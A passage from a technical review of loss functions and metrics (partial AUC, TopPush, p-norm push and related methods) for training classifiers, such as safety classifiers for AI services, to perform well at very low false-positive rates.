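or everything the ideal scorer would catch there, if that is less. For ε = 0.001, the average loss is at most 1 percentage point over FPRs up to 10%, and at most 10 points up to 1%. Up to an FPR of 0.1% the limit is 100 points, which means that the classifier may catch nothing.

Suppose that, in the example with four kinds of request, a classifier wrongly ranks kind 3 above kinds 1 and 2, perhaps because ordinary security questions contain more alarming words than real attacks do. AUC drops only from 0.948 to 0.943. At an FPR of 1% or more, TPR stays the same because the classifier still flags the same three kinds. At an FPR of 0.1%, however, TPR drops from 60% to 3%.

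The proven bounds on surrogate losses are far too weak to rule this out. For the pairwise logistic loss, Gao and Zhou show that ε is at most twice the square root of the excess loss. Keeping the average drop in TPR below 10 points over FPRs up to 0.1% requires an ε of at most 10⁻⁴, which the bound guarantees only if the excess loss is below 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. If every item is certainly harmful or certainly benign, a better bound applies, and an excess loss of 7 × 10⁻⁵ is enough. Training will often do better than these worst cases, but a developer can't check how much better because the ideal curve, and therefore ε, is unknown.

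One could instead limit the largest gap between the two curves. Clémençon and Vayatis do this in *Overlaying classifiers* by training a series of classifiers, each with a different balance between the two kinds of error, and combining them into a single score. Their guarantee covers only FPRs above a chosen cut-off a, and its error bound is proportional to 1/(a × n^¼) for n training items. Lowering the cut-off from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes 10,000 times as much data to keep the same error bound. According to *A review on ranking problems in statistical learning* (2019), some tree-based methods also approximate the ideal curve in this stricter sense, but only under strong assumptions about its shape.

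*Beyond Surrogates* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) extends the analysis to NDCG, a measure from search and recommendation that gives more weight to positives near the top of a list. AUC and NDCG have the same ideal scorer. However, the worst-case loss of NDCG for a given shortfall in AUC grows at least in proportion to the length of the list, while the worst-case loss of AUC for a given shortfall in NDCG grows only logarithmically. A good NDCG is therefore a much better guarantee of a good AUC than the reverse.

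### When the model has to compromise

A probe that only adds up weighted activations usually can't represent η exactly, so a change in its weights that corrects some pairs will put others in the wrong order. The change that corrects more pairs gives the higher AUC. Raising TPR by one percentage point at all FPRs from 10% to 50% adds 0.004 to AUC, while raising it by 50 points at all FPRs up to 0.1% adds 0.0005. If a probe can do only one of these, maximising AUC means choosing the first, which doesn't help an operator who blocks at an FPR of 0.1%. Clémençon and Vayatis made this objection to AUC in the 2000s in *Ranking the Best Instances* and proposed measures that concentrate on the highest-ranked examples.

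The surrogate losses don't follow AUC exactly in this respect. The average exponential loss over all pairs equals the average of e^(−s) over harmful items times the average of e^s over benign ones, where s is an item's score. A benign item that scores 3 points higher than another therefore counts about 20 times as much, so the loss puts considerable weight on the highest-scoring benign items. The logistic loss does this much less because the size of its gradient on each pair never exceeds 1. A benign item far above every harmful one gets at most twice the gradient of a benign item tied with them.

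Pu and colleagues also compared three losses on MovieLens-1M, a collection of film ratings.

| Loss | AUC | Share of relevant films in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, per item | 0.9047 | 15.7% |
| Logistic, per pair | 0.9212 | 18.7% |
| ListNet, over the whole list | 0.9207 | 19.4% |

The pairwise loss had the highest AUC by a small margin, but ListNet retrieved more of the relevant films. Cross-entropy came last on both measures even though it is consistent with AUC, so consistency was a poor predictor of how these losses performed with limited data. This order may not hold for safety classifiers, because recommending films to individual users is a different problem.

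Limited data is a particular problem at low FPRs. In a training set with 10,000 benign items, only the ten highest-scoring ones affect the ROC curve below an FPR of 0.1%, and a large network can memorise them. Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the area up to an FPR of β can be on new data than on the training data. The part of the bound that comes from the benign items shrinks in proportion to 1/(βn₋), where n₋ is the number of benign items. Lowering β from 10% to 0.1% therefore requires a hundred times as many benign items to keep that part the same.

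## Partial AUC: restricting the measure and the loss to low false-positive rates

If an operator will never accept an FPR above 0.1%, the most direct way to adapt AUC is to measure only the area under the ROC curve up to that rate. Partial AUC, which dates from 1989, does this, and researchers have since found several ways to train classifiers on it. The ideal scorer, which ranks items by their true probability of harm, has the highest possible TPR at every FPR and therefore the highest partial AUC. Training on partial AUC can help only because real classifiers fall short of this ideal.

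### One-way and two-way partial AUC

One-way partial AUC covers the FPRs from 0 to a limit β:

pAUC(β) = (1/β) ∫₀ᵝ TPR(u) du

Partial AUC is the average TPR over FPRs from 0 to β. It is also the chance that a random harmful item outscores a benign item drawn at random from the highest-scoring fraction β of benign items. A perfect classifier gets 1, and one that scores at random gets β/2. Partial AUC can't exceed TPR(β), so a classifier with a partial AUC of 0.8 at β = 0.1% catches at least 80% of harmful items at an FPR of 0.1%. Full AUC would have to be at least 0.9998 to guarantee the same.

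On a test set with n₊ harmful and n₋ benign items, let k be βn₋, rounded to a whole number. The estimate is

pAUC(β) ≈ (correctly ordered pairs among the harmful items and the k highest-scoring benign items) / (n₊ × k)

*Support Vector Algorithms for Optimizing the Partial Area Under the ROC Curve* (Narasimhan and Agarwal, 2016) gives a small example with four positive and five negative items. The table lists each scorer's ranking, since only the order of the scores matters. H marks a harmful item and B a benign one.

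| | Ranking, from highest to lowest score |
|---|---|
| Scorer 1 | H B B H H H B B B |
| Scorer 2 | H H B B B B H H B |

Scorer 1 orders 14 of the 20 pairs correctly and Scorer 2 orders 12, so their AUCs are 0.70 and 0.60. At β = 0.2, only the highest-ranked of the five benign items counts. Scorer 1 ranks one of the four harmful items above it and Scorer 2 ranks two above it, so their partial AUCs are 0.25 and 0.50. At β = 0.6, both scorers order 6 of 12 pairs correctly, and at β = 0.8 Scorer 1 is ahead again, with 0.625 against 0.50.

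Two-way partial AUC adds a lower limit α on TPR. *Stochastic Primal-Dual Double Block-Coordinate for Two-way Partial AUC Maximization* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) motivates it with tasks such as medical diagnosis, where false alarms and missed cases both have serious consequences. The estimate compares the k highest-scoring benign items with only the lowest-scoring 1 − α share of the harmful ones. For α = 0.5 and β = 0.6, Scorer 1 ranks 2 of 6 pairs correctly and Scorer 2 ranks none correctly, although their one-way partial AUCs are equal. Two-way partial AUC suits an operator who insists on a minimum TPR, but it is zero for any classifier whose TPR at β is no higher than α, so it can't rank classifiers that all miss the minimum.

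### Why partial AUC is harder to optimise

Full AUC averages over a fixed set of pairs, whereas the pairs in partial AUC depend on the scorer. Suppose a question about disinfectants scores in the top 0.1% of benign items. Training lowers its score until it leaves that group, and another benign item, which had not affected the loss until then, takes its place. The training program therefore has to keep recomputing which benign items score highest.

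Narasimhan and Agarwal found a way around this for ranges that start at an FPR of zero. The higher a benign item's score, the fewer harmful items outscore it, so the k highest-scoring benign items are also the k that make the ordinary AUC loss as large as possible. The partial AUC loss is therefore the maximum of the AUC loss over all choices of k benign items. With the hinge loss and a scorer that adds up weighted features, each of these AUC losses is convex. Their maximum is then convex too, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum. The method fails for ranges that start above zero, such as 2% to 5%, because they leave out the highest-scoring benign items.

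### Support vector methods

Narasimhan and Agarwal used this result to train a structural support vector machine, a method that expresses the loss as a list of constraints on the weights. There is one constraint for each choice of k benign items and each ordering of the selected items, which is far too many to write down, so their algorithm starts with none. In each round it sorts the benign items by their current scores, takes the top k, finds the constraint that the current weights violate most, adds it to the list and solves the problem again. It stops when the weights violate no constraint by more than a small tolerance.

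For ranges starting at zero, this selects the benign items exactly and finds the lowest possible hinge loss, which approximates the number of misordered pairs. Each round takes about as much computation as sorting the training data. That is somewhat less than a round for full AUC, but the method usually needs more rounds, so training often takes longer.

They tested the method on 2,865 pairs of yeast proteins known to interact and 237,384 random pairs they assumed did not. For FPRs up to 5% and up to 10%, it almost always reached a higher partial AUC than the same kind of machine trained on full AUC, and the advantage was larger with less training data. This is encouraging for simple probes, which also add up weighted features, but large neural networks need a method that doesn't go through all the data before every update.

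### Reweighting and a learned cut-off

Neural networks train on mini-batches, which are small random samples of the training data. SOPA (Zhu et al., 2022) adapts partial AUC to mini-batches using distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss under the least favourable reweighting of the data. Suppose no benign item can have more than 1/β times its normal weight and the total weight is fixed. The least favourable weighting then gives the maximum weight to the β share of benign items with the largest losses and no weight to the rest, which is exactly the selection partial AUC requires.

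The program can find this selection without sorting. For any list of losses ℓ, the average of the largest β share equals the smallest value, over all cut-offs c, of

c + (1/β) × average of max(0, ℓ − c)

If four benign items have losses of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and β = 0.5, the two largest losses average 4. The formula also gives 3 + 2 × (2/4) = 4 when c = 3, but it gives 4.5 when c = 0 or c = 4. The program can therefore treat c as one more number to learn, raising c when more than a β share of the losses exceed it and lowering c when fewer do.

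SOPA learns a separate cut-off for each harmful item and optimises partial AUC exactly, apart from the surrogate loss. But its max(0, ℓ − c) term has a corner where the loss ℓ equals the cut-off c, which slows training. SOPA-S replaces the cut-off with weights that rise smoothly with the loss, so it optimises only an approximation to partial AUC. Both methods compare every harmful item in a mini-batch with every benign item in it.

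The exact two-way version, SOTA, takes more computation because each step updates a number for every harmful item in the training set. Zhou and colleagues reduced this computation by updating only the numbers for harmful items in the current mini-batch. On a collection of molecules, with FPR up to 50% and TPR of at least 50%, their method reached a two-way partial AUC of 0.904, compared with 0.715 for cross-entropy and 0.722 for training on full AUC. On scans of adrenal glands, training on full AUC scored slightly higher than their method, at 0.554 against 0.546.

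### Dropping the pairs

The two methods that Jiang and colleagues described in December 2025 use the squared loss, whose average over all pairs depends only on the means and variances of the two groups of scores, so they don't need to compare pairs. The same formula holds for partial AUC if the benign mean and variance cover only the top β share of benign items, which a single learned cut-off selects. The program learns the two means and one more number for the gap between them, and each item then contributes to the loss separately. A mini-batch with 100 harmful and 900 benign items takes 1,000 calculations instead of 90,000.

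The methods differ in how they handle the corner at the cut-off. PAUCI, which first appeared in 2022, smooths it, introducing an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/κ, where κ sets the sharpness. UPAUCI, the newer method, keeps the selection exact by learning a weight between 0 and 1 for every benign training item, which takes more memory. In practice, it also includes a small term that stabilises training but makes the result slightly inexact.

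| Method | Surrogate loss | Selection of benign items | Work per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector | Hinge | Exact | Sorts all training data |
| SOPA | Pairwise | Exact | All pairs in the mini-batch |
| SOPA-S | Pairwise | Approximate | All pairs in the mini-batch |
| PAUCI | Squared | Approximate | Each item in the mini-batch |
| UPAUCI | Squared | Exact except for a small stabilising term | Each item in the mini-batch |

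Jiang and colleagues also prove that their methods need fewer steps. The number of steps needed to reach a tolerance ε grows as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε⁴ for one-way and 1/ε⁶ for two-way partial AUC with SOPA's exact approach. Halving the tolerance thus multiplies the number of steps by 8, 16 and 64 respectively, though the methods don't all measure tolerance in the same way.

PAUCI's approximation could become a serious problem at a very small β. Zhou and colleagues tested it with values of κ between 2 and 6. At κ = 6, a benign item whose loss is 1 below the cut-off still gets about 0.25% of the full weight. If there are 999 such items for each one above the cut-off, their combined weight is about two and a half times the weight of the one item that should count.

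### Experiments with limits of 30% and 50%

Jiang and colleagues compared these methods on four image collections. In three of them, they removed images until the rarest category had a hundredth as many as the most common, and they used one group of categories, such as birds or vehicles, as the positives. The fourth, iNaturalist 2021, is naturally unbalanced, and they used its 20,460 pictures of fungi as positives and 151,560 pictures of insects as negatives. They trained the same type of network with every method, starting with ten passes of cross-entropy, and used mini-batches of 1,024 images. The table shows the average over ten runs on iNaturalist.

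| Training method | One-way, β = 0.3 | One-way, β = 0.5 | Two-way, β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.920 | 0.936 | 0.808 |
| Full AUC | 0.928 | 0.944 | 0.815 |
| Top benign items of each mini-batch | 0.937 | 0.953 | 0.825 |
| SOPA | 0.934 | 0.949 | 0.821 |
| SOPA-S | 0.936 | 0.952 | 0.823 |
| PAUCI | 0.935 | 0.950 | 0.822 |
| UPAUCI | 0.959 | 0.974 | 0.846 |

(The two-way column counts the lowest-scoring 30% of positives. The paper labels this a TPR of at least 0.3, but it corresponds to at least 0.7.)

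UPAUCI was clearly the best here, halving cross-entropy's distance from a perfect score at β = 0.3. It also won most of the other comparisons, with its largest gains on Tiny ImageNet. The paper's conclusion that exact methods are preferable to approximate ones is supported by these figures only for UPAUCI. SOPA-S slightly outperformed the exact SOPA, and so did the simplest method, which takes the highest-scoring benign items in each mini-batch and has no guarantee of converging to the best partial AUC. Training on full AUC did not reliably improve on cross-entropy. With birds as the positives in CIFAR-10, it scored 0.733 at β = 0.3, against 0.742 for cross-entropy.

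These results are very weak evidence about performance at an FPR of 0.1%, because FPRs up to 0.1% make up only one three-hundredth of the range up to 30%. Raising TPR by 50 percentage points at every FPR up to 0.1% would add 0.0017 to the partial AUC, about a third of the standard deviation between UPAUCI's runs. The earlier bounds for full AUC also apply when the FPR range is restricted. UPAUCI's partial AUC of 0.959 doesn't guarantee any detection at FPRs below about 1.2%. If the ROC curve is concave, it guarantees a TPR of at least 4% at an FPR of 0.1%.

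Other work on partial AUC has used tighter limits, but still much looser ones than a blocking classifier needs.

| Work | FPR ranges tested |
|---|---|
| Narasimhan and Agarwal | 0–5%, 0–10%, 2–5%, 1.35–2.02% |
| Kumagai and colleagues | 0–10%, 0–20%, 10–20% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 0–30%, 0–50% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 0–50%, 0–75% |

The narrowest range comes from a breast cancer detection contest, whose organisers chose it after surveys of radiologists. In that range, the support vector method reached a partial AUC of 0.638, compared with 0.612 for training on full AUC. This result is the most relevant of these to safety classifiers, but the range still excludes every FPR below 1.35%. Narasimhan and Agarwal also note that an existing ranking method, the Infinite Push, corresponds to β = 1/n₋, where only the highest-scoring benign item counts.

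### How much training data a small β requires

Under the bound by Jiang and colleagues introduced earlier, the surrogate loss on new data is, with high probability, at most

K/(K − 1) × training loss + a term of order 1/n₊ + 1/(βn₋)

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of harmful and benign training items, K is any number above 1, and the order omits logarithmic factors. The product βn₋ is the number of benign items in the restricted false-positive range, and it serves as the effective benign sample size in the bound.

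For iNaturalist, 70% of the insect pictures were used for training, about 106,000 negatives. At β = 0.3, about 32,000 of them count at any one time. At β = 0.001, only 106 would, and having 32,000 count would require 32 million negatives. A developer with 1,000 harmful examples would need a million benign ones at β = 0.001, compared with about 3,300 at β = 0.3, to make the benign part of the bound as small as the harmful part.

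In an older bound by Narasimhan and Agarwal, the benign part shrinks as 1/(β√n₋), again ignoring logarithms. Lowering β from 0.3 to 0.001 therefore requires 90,000 times as many benign items to keep that part the same, compared with 300 times in the newer bound. However, the newer bound multiplies the training loss by K/(K − 1), which is 2 for K = 2. A larger K brings this factor closer to 1 but increases the other term. The newer bound therefore improves most on the older one when the training loss is close to zero, which is unlikely if the data contain many requests that could be either harmful or harmless.

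A developer can't use either bound to work out how many examples to collect. Both omit constants that grow with the complexity of the model, and for a network with millions of parameters the bounds are probably too loose to guarantee anything useful. Their dependence on β is more informative because it comes directly from the small number of benign items that influence the loss.

### Learning from harmful examples and unlabeled traffic

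A popular AI service can collect millions of exchanges, but labeling them is expensive and raises privacy concerns. The developer may have a small set of known attacks and a large amount of mostly benign traffic. Kumagai and colleagues developed a method for this kind of data, and malware detection was one of their motivating examples. Some of the same researchers had already applied partial AUC to security logs in 2024.

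Their method relies on the fact that unlabeled traffic is a mixture of harmful and benign items. If p is the base rate, then at any threshold

FPR = (flag rate − p × TPR) / (1 − p)

The developer can estimate the flag rate from the unlabeled traffic and the TPR from the known attacks. In the earlier table of 10,000 exchanges, the flag rate was 1.79%, the base rate 1% and the TPR 80%. The formula gives (1.79% − 0.80%)/0.99 = 1%, the correct FPR, without any benign labels. Kumagai and colleagues use the same subtraction to find the threshold for β and to estimate partial AUC, then train on a smoothed version of that estimate.

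They tested this on eight image and tabular datasets, with 30 to 100 known positives, 5,000 unlabeled items and base rates of 10% and 20%. Across β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the method was the best or statistically tied with the best in 31 of 32 comparisons. On handwritten digits with a base rate of 20%, it reached a partial AUC of 0.633 at β = 0.1, while a method that treated all unlabeled items as negatives reached 0.473.

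With a base rate of 1%, that simpler method did about as well. Harmful requests are often rarer than that, but the result doesn't show that a developer can treat all traffic as benign when the FPR must be very low. The tests used β = 0.2, so at most about one in twenty of the highest-scoring items could be positive. At a base rate of 0.1% and an FPR of 0.1%, a very good classifier flags about as many harmful items as benign ones. Treating all of them as benign would train it to give lower scores to attacks it had correctly found.

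The alternative is to know the base rate very precisely. Suppose it is 0.1% and the classifier has a TPR of 80% at an FPR of 0.1%. A developer who assumes a base rate of zero will estimate the FPR at 0.18%, and one who assumes 0.2% will estimate it at 0.02%. Kumagai and colleagues prove that the error in partial AUC caused by assuming a base rate q is at most

3|q − p| / (β(1 − q))

At β = 0.2, an error of one percentage point in the estimated base rate changes partial AUC by at most about 0.15. At β = 0.001, the error must be no more than 0.005 percentage points to stay within the same limit. When the true base rate was 20%, estimates from the data ranged from 9.6% to 38.2%. The method still worked well at β = 0.2, but such estimates would be useless at β = 0.001.

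Finding the threshold is difficult even with the right base rate. On two datasets, thresholds meant to give an FPR of 10% gave between 10.7% and 14.0% on separate negatives during training. Thresholds meant to give an FPR of zero gave between 1.3% and 6.4%. Having more known positives helped. But the method estimates its thresholds from mini-batches of 1,000 unlabeled items, so a single item changes the estimated FPR by at least 0.1 percentage points.

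It also assumes that the known positives are a random sample of all positives. Attacks that a company's own testers wrote may be easier or harder to detect than those in real traffic. If so, the developer would subtract the wrong TPR, which distorts the estimated FPR in the same way as a wrong base rate.

### Problems that remain with the right β

Partial AUC averages the TPR over a range of FPRs, so setting β to the highest acceptable FPR doesn't make it equivalent to detection at that FPR. Suppose one classifier catches 60% of harmful items at every FPR up to 0.1%, and another's TPR rises in a straight line from 0 at an FPR of zero to 100% at 0.1%. Their partial AUCs at β = 0.1% are 0.60 and 0.50. An operator who can use the full 0.1% would prefer the second classifier, because it catches every harmful item at that FPR. The first is better for an operator who might later have to lower the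 FPR to 0.05% or less.

During training, a small β focuses the loss on the relevant errors but leaves few benign items to learn from. A larger β includes more benign items but also more irrelevant errors. The best β for training may therefore be larger than the FPR at which the classifier will run. Zhou and colleagues tuned β, trying training values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.75.

Training with mini-batches is particularly difficult when β is very small. At β = 0.3, a batch of 1,024 benign items contains about 307 that count toward the loss. At β = 0.001 it contains one on average, and 36% of such batches contain none. With the batches of 64 that Zhou and colleagues normally used, at least 94% would contain none. A learned cut-off carries over between batches, so it doesn't have to be estimated afresh each time, but a batch with no benign items above the cut-off still doesn't show which benign scores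 to lower. When one does appear, the loss multiplies its influence by 1/β, or 1,000, so training alternates between no signal and a very strong one. Developers could reduce this problem by regularly scoring a large pool of benign exchanges and drawing more of each batch from the highest-scoring ones, with smaller weights to compensate for the oversampling.

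## Losses that reward only the top of the ranking

When β in partial AUC is as small as a dataset allows, only the highest-scoring benign item counts. Partial AUC then measures the share of harmful items that score higher than every benign item, which researchers call positives at the top. This share equals the TPR at an FPR of zero on that dataset. Top-of-list losses train a classifier to increase this share or a less strict version of it. Most of these losses come from research on search engines and recommendation lists, whose users rarely look past the first few results.

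For each benign item j, let hⱼ be the share of harmful items that score no higher than it. Ignoring ties,

1 − AUC = average of hⱼ over all benign items

1 − positives at the top = largest hⱼ

Li, Jin and Zhou (2014), in *Top Rank Optimization in Linear Time*, use this relation to show that AUC implies little about the very top of the ranking. With 100,000 benign items, an AUC of 0.99999 or lower guarantees nothing about the top. The earlier lower limit on TPR gives the same threshold for β = 0.001%.

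### From the average benign item to the worst one

Rudin (2009), in *The P-Norm Push*, proposed a measure between these two extremes, which in this notation is

( average of hⱼᵖ )^(1/p)

At p = 1 this equals 1 − AUC, and as p grows it approaches the largest hⱼ. The table gives its values for the earlier ranking of ten exchanges and for the two swaps that each raised AUC from 0.80 to 0.84.

| Ranking | p = 1 | p = 4 | p = 16 | Largest hⱼ |
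|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| After the swap near the top | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| After the swap near the bottom | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

At p = 4, the swap near the bottom already makes almost no difference.

For training, a surrogate loss φ of the score difference replaces the count of misordered pairs. *Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Stochastic Optimization* (2022) writes the result as an average over benign items:

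L = (1/n₋) Σⱼ ( (1/n₊) Σᵢ φ(s(xᵢ⁺) − s(xⱼ⁻)) )ᵖ

The inner average measures how badly benign item j outscores the harmful items. If it is twice as large for one benign item as for another, raising it to the power p gives the first item 2^(p−1) times as much weight in the gradient, which is 8 times for p = 4 and 32,768 times for p = 16.

Rudin tested this on simulated telescope data, with 1,000 events for training and about 18,000 for testing. AUC rose from 0.837 at p = 1 to 0.840 at p = 2, then fell to 0.829 at p = 64. Over the same range, the p = 16 measure on the test data improved by about 11%. The drop in AUC was small, but this was a single run.

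A large p also requires more data, because the loss then depends on only a few benign items. In the simpler of Rudin's two bounds, raising p by 1 multiplies the required number of benign items by 16/ε², where ε is the tolerated error, or by 1,600 for ε = 0.1. In the second bound, the required number grows much more slowly with p if even the best available scorer has a sizeable loss.

Rudin's original algorithm processes every item at every step, and *Finite-Sum Coupled Compositional Stochastic Optimization* replaces it with an algorithm that uses mini-batches. Rudin and others used the p-norm push to decide which manholes in New York City to repair first. *RELand* (2023) added the p-norm push to the cross-entropy loss of models that estimate landmine risk, including a neural network. The added term tended to make the predicted probabilities extremely confident, so an operator can't assume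 that such scores are accurate probabilities.

Agarwal (2011), in *Infinite push*, took p to infinity, which leaves only the worst benign item:

L = maxⱼ (1/n₊) Σᵢ φ(s(xᵢ⁺) − s(xⱼ⁻))

Agarwal's algorithm needs a variable for every pair of one harmful and one benign item, so 1,000 harmful and 100,000 benign items require 100 million variables. *Sparse Support Vector Infinite Push* (Rakotomamonjy, 2012) adapts the method to scorers that use only a few of the available features, but still works with all pairs.

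### TopPush and the single comparison

Li and colleagues noticed that the pairs are unnecessary. Since φ never rises as the score difference grows, the highest-scoring benign item gives the largest loss for every harmful item. The maximum can therefore move inside the sum:

L = (1/n₊) Σᵢ φ(s(xᵢ⁺) − T), where T = maxⱼ s(xⱼ⁻)

This is the infinite push loss, computed by comparing each harmful item only with the threshold T. The resulting algorithm, TopPush, needs one variable per item, and its computation grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. On a collection of 4,601 emails, TopPush took 0.15 seconds while the infinite push took half an hour, and the two methods placed nearly the same share of positives at the top.

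Li and colleagues compared TopPush with other linear scorers, tuning each method for the highest share of positives at the top. The table shows averages over 30 random splits for four of their datasets. Logistic regression minimises cross-entropy.

| Dataset | Benign test items | Positives at the top, logistic regression | Positives at the top, TopPush | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, TopPush |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
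| Spam email | 930 | 7% | 13% | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Newsgroup posts | 6,300 | 9% | 19% | 0.973 | 0.969 |
| Network intrusions | 25,700 | 22% | 63% | 0.972 | 0.969 |
| URLs | 535,000 | 36% | 47% | 0.992 | 0.988 |

Anyone choosing by AUC would have picked logistic regression, which minimizes cross-entropy, all four times. On the network intrusions, that choice would have lost almost two thirds of the detections at an FPR of zero. Two other methods came closer to TopPush on the intrusions. A support vector machine with tuned penalties for the two kinds of error found 56% of them, and Narasimhan and Agarwal's partial-AUC method with β = 1/n₋ matched TopPush at 63%.

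The results also aren't comparable between rows, because the target gets stricter as the number of benign items grows. Ranking above all 930 benign emails requires an FPR below about 0.1%, while ranking above all 535,000 benign URLs requires one below 0.0002%.

TopPush's guarantee on new data is less strict than its training target. It applies to the share of harmful items that have at most a fraction δ of benign items ranked above them, where δ is on the order of √(ln n₊ / n₋). For 1,000 harmful and 100,000 benign items, this is 0.8%, and the omitted constants make it larger. With the same 1,000 harmful items, reaching 0.1% would take about 7 million benign items even without those constants.

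### Passing the gradient through the threshold

In ordinary training, each item's loss depends only on its own score. In TopPush it also depends on T, which is the score of another item and changes with the weights. Adam, Mácha and Šmídl (2020), in *DeepTopPush*, handle this in neural networks with the chain rule. If x* is the highest-scoring benign item, then T = s(x*), and the gradient is

∇L = (1/n₊) Σᵢ gᵢ × (∇s(x*) − ∇s(xᵢ⁺))

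where gᵢ ≥ 0 is the steepness of the loss for harmful item i. A training step raises the scores of the harmful items that are too low and lowers the score of x* with their combined strength. It doesn't act directly on any other benign item.

One could instead treat T as a constant during each step and recompute it afterwards. The gradient then only pushes the harmful scores up, and training can do this by scaling up all scores, which raises T too. *DeepTopPush* gives an example in which the weights grow without limit and the ranking never improves.

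Another difficulty is that a threshold set from a single mini-batch is much too low. The experiments used batches of 32 images with at least five positives, which leaves at most 27 negatives, and on average about 3.6% of all negatives outscore the best of 27. DeepTopPush therefore carries the highest-scoring negative over into the next batch, where it sets the threshold again unless a new negative outscores it. In one run, the threshold reached its true value after six changes. Carrying the negative over improved results in 8 of 12 comparisons and made them slightly worse in the rest.

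Adam and colleagues measured precision at several TPRs on collections of small images, such as handwritten digits and house numbers. The FPRs in the table are approximate conversions that assume one positive in ten images, which is typical of these collections.

| TPR | Precision, cross-entropy | Precision, DeepTopPush | FPR, cross-entropy | FPR, DeepTopPush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.1% | 99.1% | 0.02% | 0.005% |
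| 20% | 91.4% | 97.1% | 0.2% | 0.07% |
| 40% | 89.9% | 93.4% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 75.9% | 79.5% | 2.8% | 2.3% |

DeepTopPush cut false positives by about two thirds at a TPR of 20%, but by less than a fifth at 80%. Training took roughly 10% to 30% longer. Unlike most experiments on partial AUC, these experiments reached the FPRs that matter for blocking, but they used much easier data than conversations. Anthropic's softmax-weighted probe loss also gives more weight to high scores, but these are the scores of tokens within one exchange.

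### What one mislabelled attack can do

Suppose a classifier ranks 80% of harmful items above all 100,000 benign ones. Then someone adds an attack to the benign set by mistake, and it outscores 95% of the harmful items. The positives-at-the-top metric falls from 80% to 5%, while AUC changes by about 0.00001. TopPush would then lower the score of this one attack, and the scores of similar attacks too. DeepTopPush would carry the attack over from batch to batch until its score had dropped far enough.

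*General Framework for Binary Classification on Top Samples* (Adam, Mácha and colleagues, 2020) shows that training can fail completely. In its example, a vertical line separates the benign items on the left from the harmful ones on the right, except for one benign item far to the right. A scorer that uses the horizontal position orders everything else perfectly. Harmful items score 0.5 on average, but the outlier sets T at 2, so the average hinge loss is 1 + 2 − 0.5 = 2.5. A scorer that gives every item a score of zero can't tell any two items apart, but its loss is only 1, so minimizing the TopPush loss favors it over the first scorer.

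A partial remedy, called TopPushK in the paper, is to use the average of the k highest benign scores as the threshold. In the example, this lowers T to about 2/k and the loss to 0.5 + 2/k, so the useful scorer has the lower loss if k is at least 5. More outliers would require a larger k.

Benign sets drawn from real traffic will usually contain such errors. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 100,000 contains about ten attacks. A developer who labels the whole sample benign will almost certainly mislabel at least one attack, and a good classifier will rank it near the top. A threshold set for a 0.1% FPR on this sample flags 100 items. If eight of them are attacks, the other 92 are benign and the actual FPR is 0.092%, which is a negligible difference.

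The tolerance has a limit, however. At a base rate of 0.1%, the sample contains about 100 attacks. If 80 of them exceed the threshold, only 20 benign items do, so the classifier runs at an FPR of 0.02% and misses attacks that the operator's limit would allow it to catch. A quantile therefore works well only if the base rate is far below the FPR limit or someone checks the labels. Checking the few hundred highest-scoring "benign" exchanges would remove the most harmful errors with little work.

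When harmless and harmful users send the same requests, positives at the top is a poor target even if every label is correct. In the earlier example with four kinds of request, the most suspicious kind included 0.05% of benign items, or 50 out of 100,000. A classifier that can't distinguish requests of the same kind will rank hardly any harmful items above all 50. As the dataset grows, positives at the top approaches zero for every scorer, even though the best one still catches 60% of harmful items at an FPR of 0.1%.

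### Flagging a fixed share or a fixed number

*Accuracy at the Top*, by Boyd, Cortes and colleagues, sets the threshold at a quantile of all scores, harmful and benign together, so that a chosen share τ of items score above it. The loss penalises harmful items below the threshold and benign items above it. This problem isn't convex, but the threshold always equals the score of some training item. The method therefore solves a separate convex problem for each item, with the threshold fixed at that item's score, and keeps the solution whose item is closest to the true quantile. A training set of 101,000 items would require solving 101,000 problems. On 351 radar signals, precision in the top 5% was 91%, compared with 86% for the infinite push.

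Setting the threshold at a quantile of all scores limits the flag rate (the share of all items flagged) rather than the FPR. The two are nearly equal in real traffic if attacks are rare enough, but training sets usually contain a much larger share of attacks. With 1,000 harmful and 100,000 benign items, the top 0.1% contains 101 items. A scorer that places only harmful items there achieves the best possible result, even though it catches only about 10% of the harmful items.

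Precision among the top k suits a team of reviewers who can read k exchanges a day. In *Surrogate Functions for Maximizing Precision at the Top*, Kar, Narasimhan and Jain (2015) found that the existing convex surrogate for this measure can favour the wrong scorer when there are more than k harmful items, even if a perfect ranking is possible. Their "ramp" surrogate takes the set of k items with the largest total score, counting one extra point for each benign item, and subtracts from that total the scores of the k highest-scoring harmful items.

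For example, let k = 2, with harmful items at 5, 4 and 0 and benign ones at 4.5 and 1. The largest total is 5 + 4.5 + 1 = 10.5, and subtracting 5 + 4 gives a loss of 1.5. If the benign item at 4.5 drops to 2.5, the loss is zero, even though the third harmful item still scores below both benign ones. The ramp isn't convex, and Kar and colleagues also give two convex versions, but these are guaranteed to find a perfect top k only under stricter conditions on how well harmful and benign scores separate. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem anyway, so the ramp may be the better choice there.

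Boyd and colleagues object that the meaning of k depends on the size of the dataset. The top 100 exchanges are 1% of a dataset of 10,000 but only 0.01% of a dataset of a million.

### Training under a limit on false positives

Neyman–Pearson classification maximises TPR while keeping FPR at or below a limit β. Its loss can have the same form as TopPush's, except that T is the score that a share β of benign items exceed. *Constrained Classification and Ranking via Quantiles* (2018) describes the general idea of replacing a limit on such a rate with a quantile of the scores, which removes the constraint from the optimisation.

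With 100,000 benign items and β = 0.1%, T is roughly the 100th-highest benign score. The gradient passes through T, as in DeepTopPush, but it pushes down only the benign score at the threshold, not those above it. The exact quantile also isn't a convex function of the weights, so Adam, Mácha and colleagues tested two convex approximations. TopMean-NP uses the mean of the top β share of benign scores, which spreads the downward push evenly over them. Pat&Mat-NP replaces the count of benign items above the threshold with a smooth overestimate, so its threshold is higher than the exact one.

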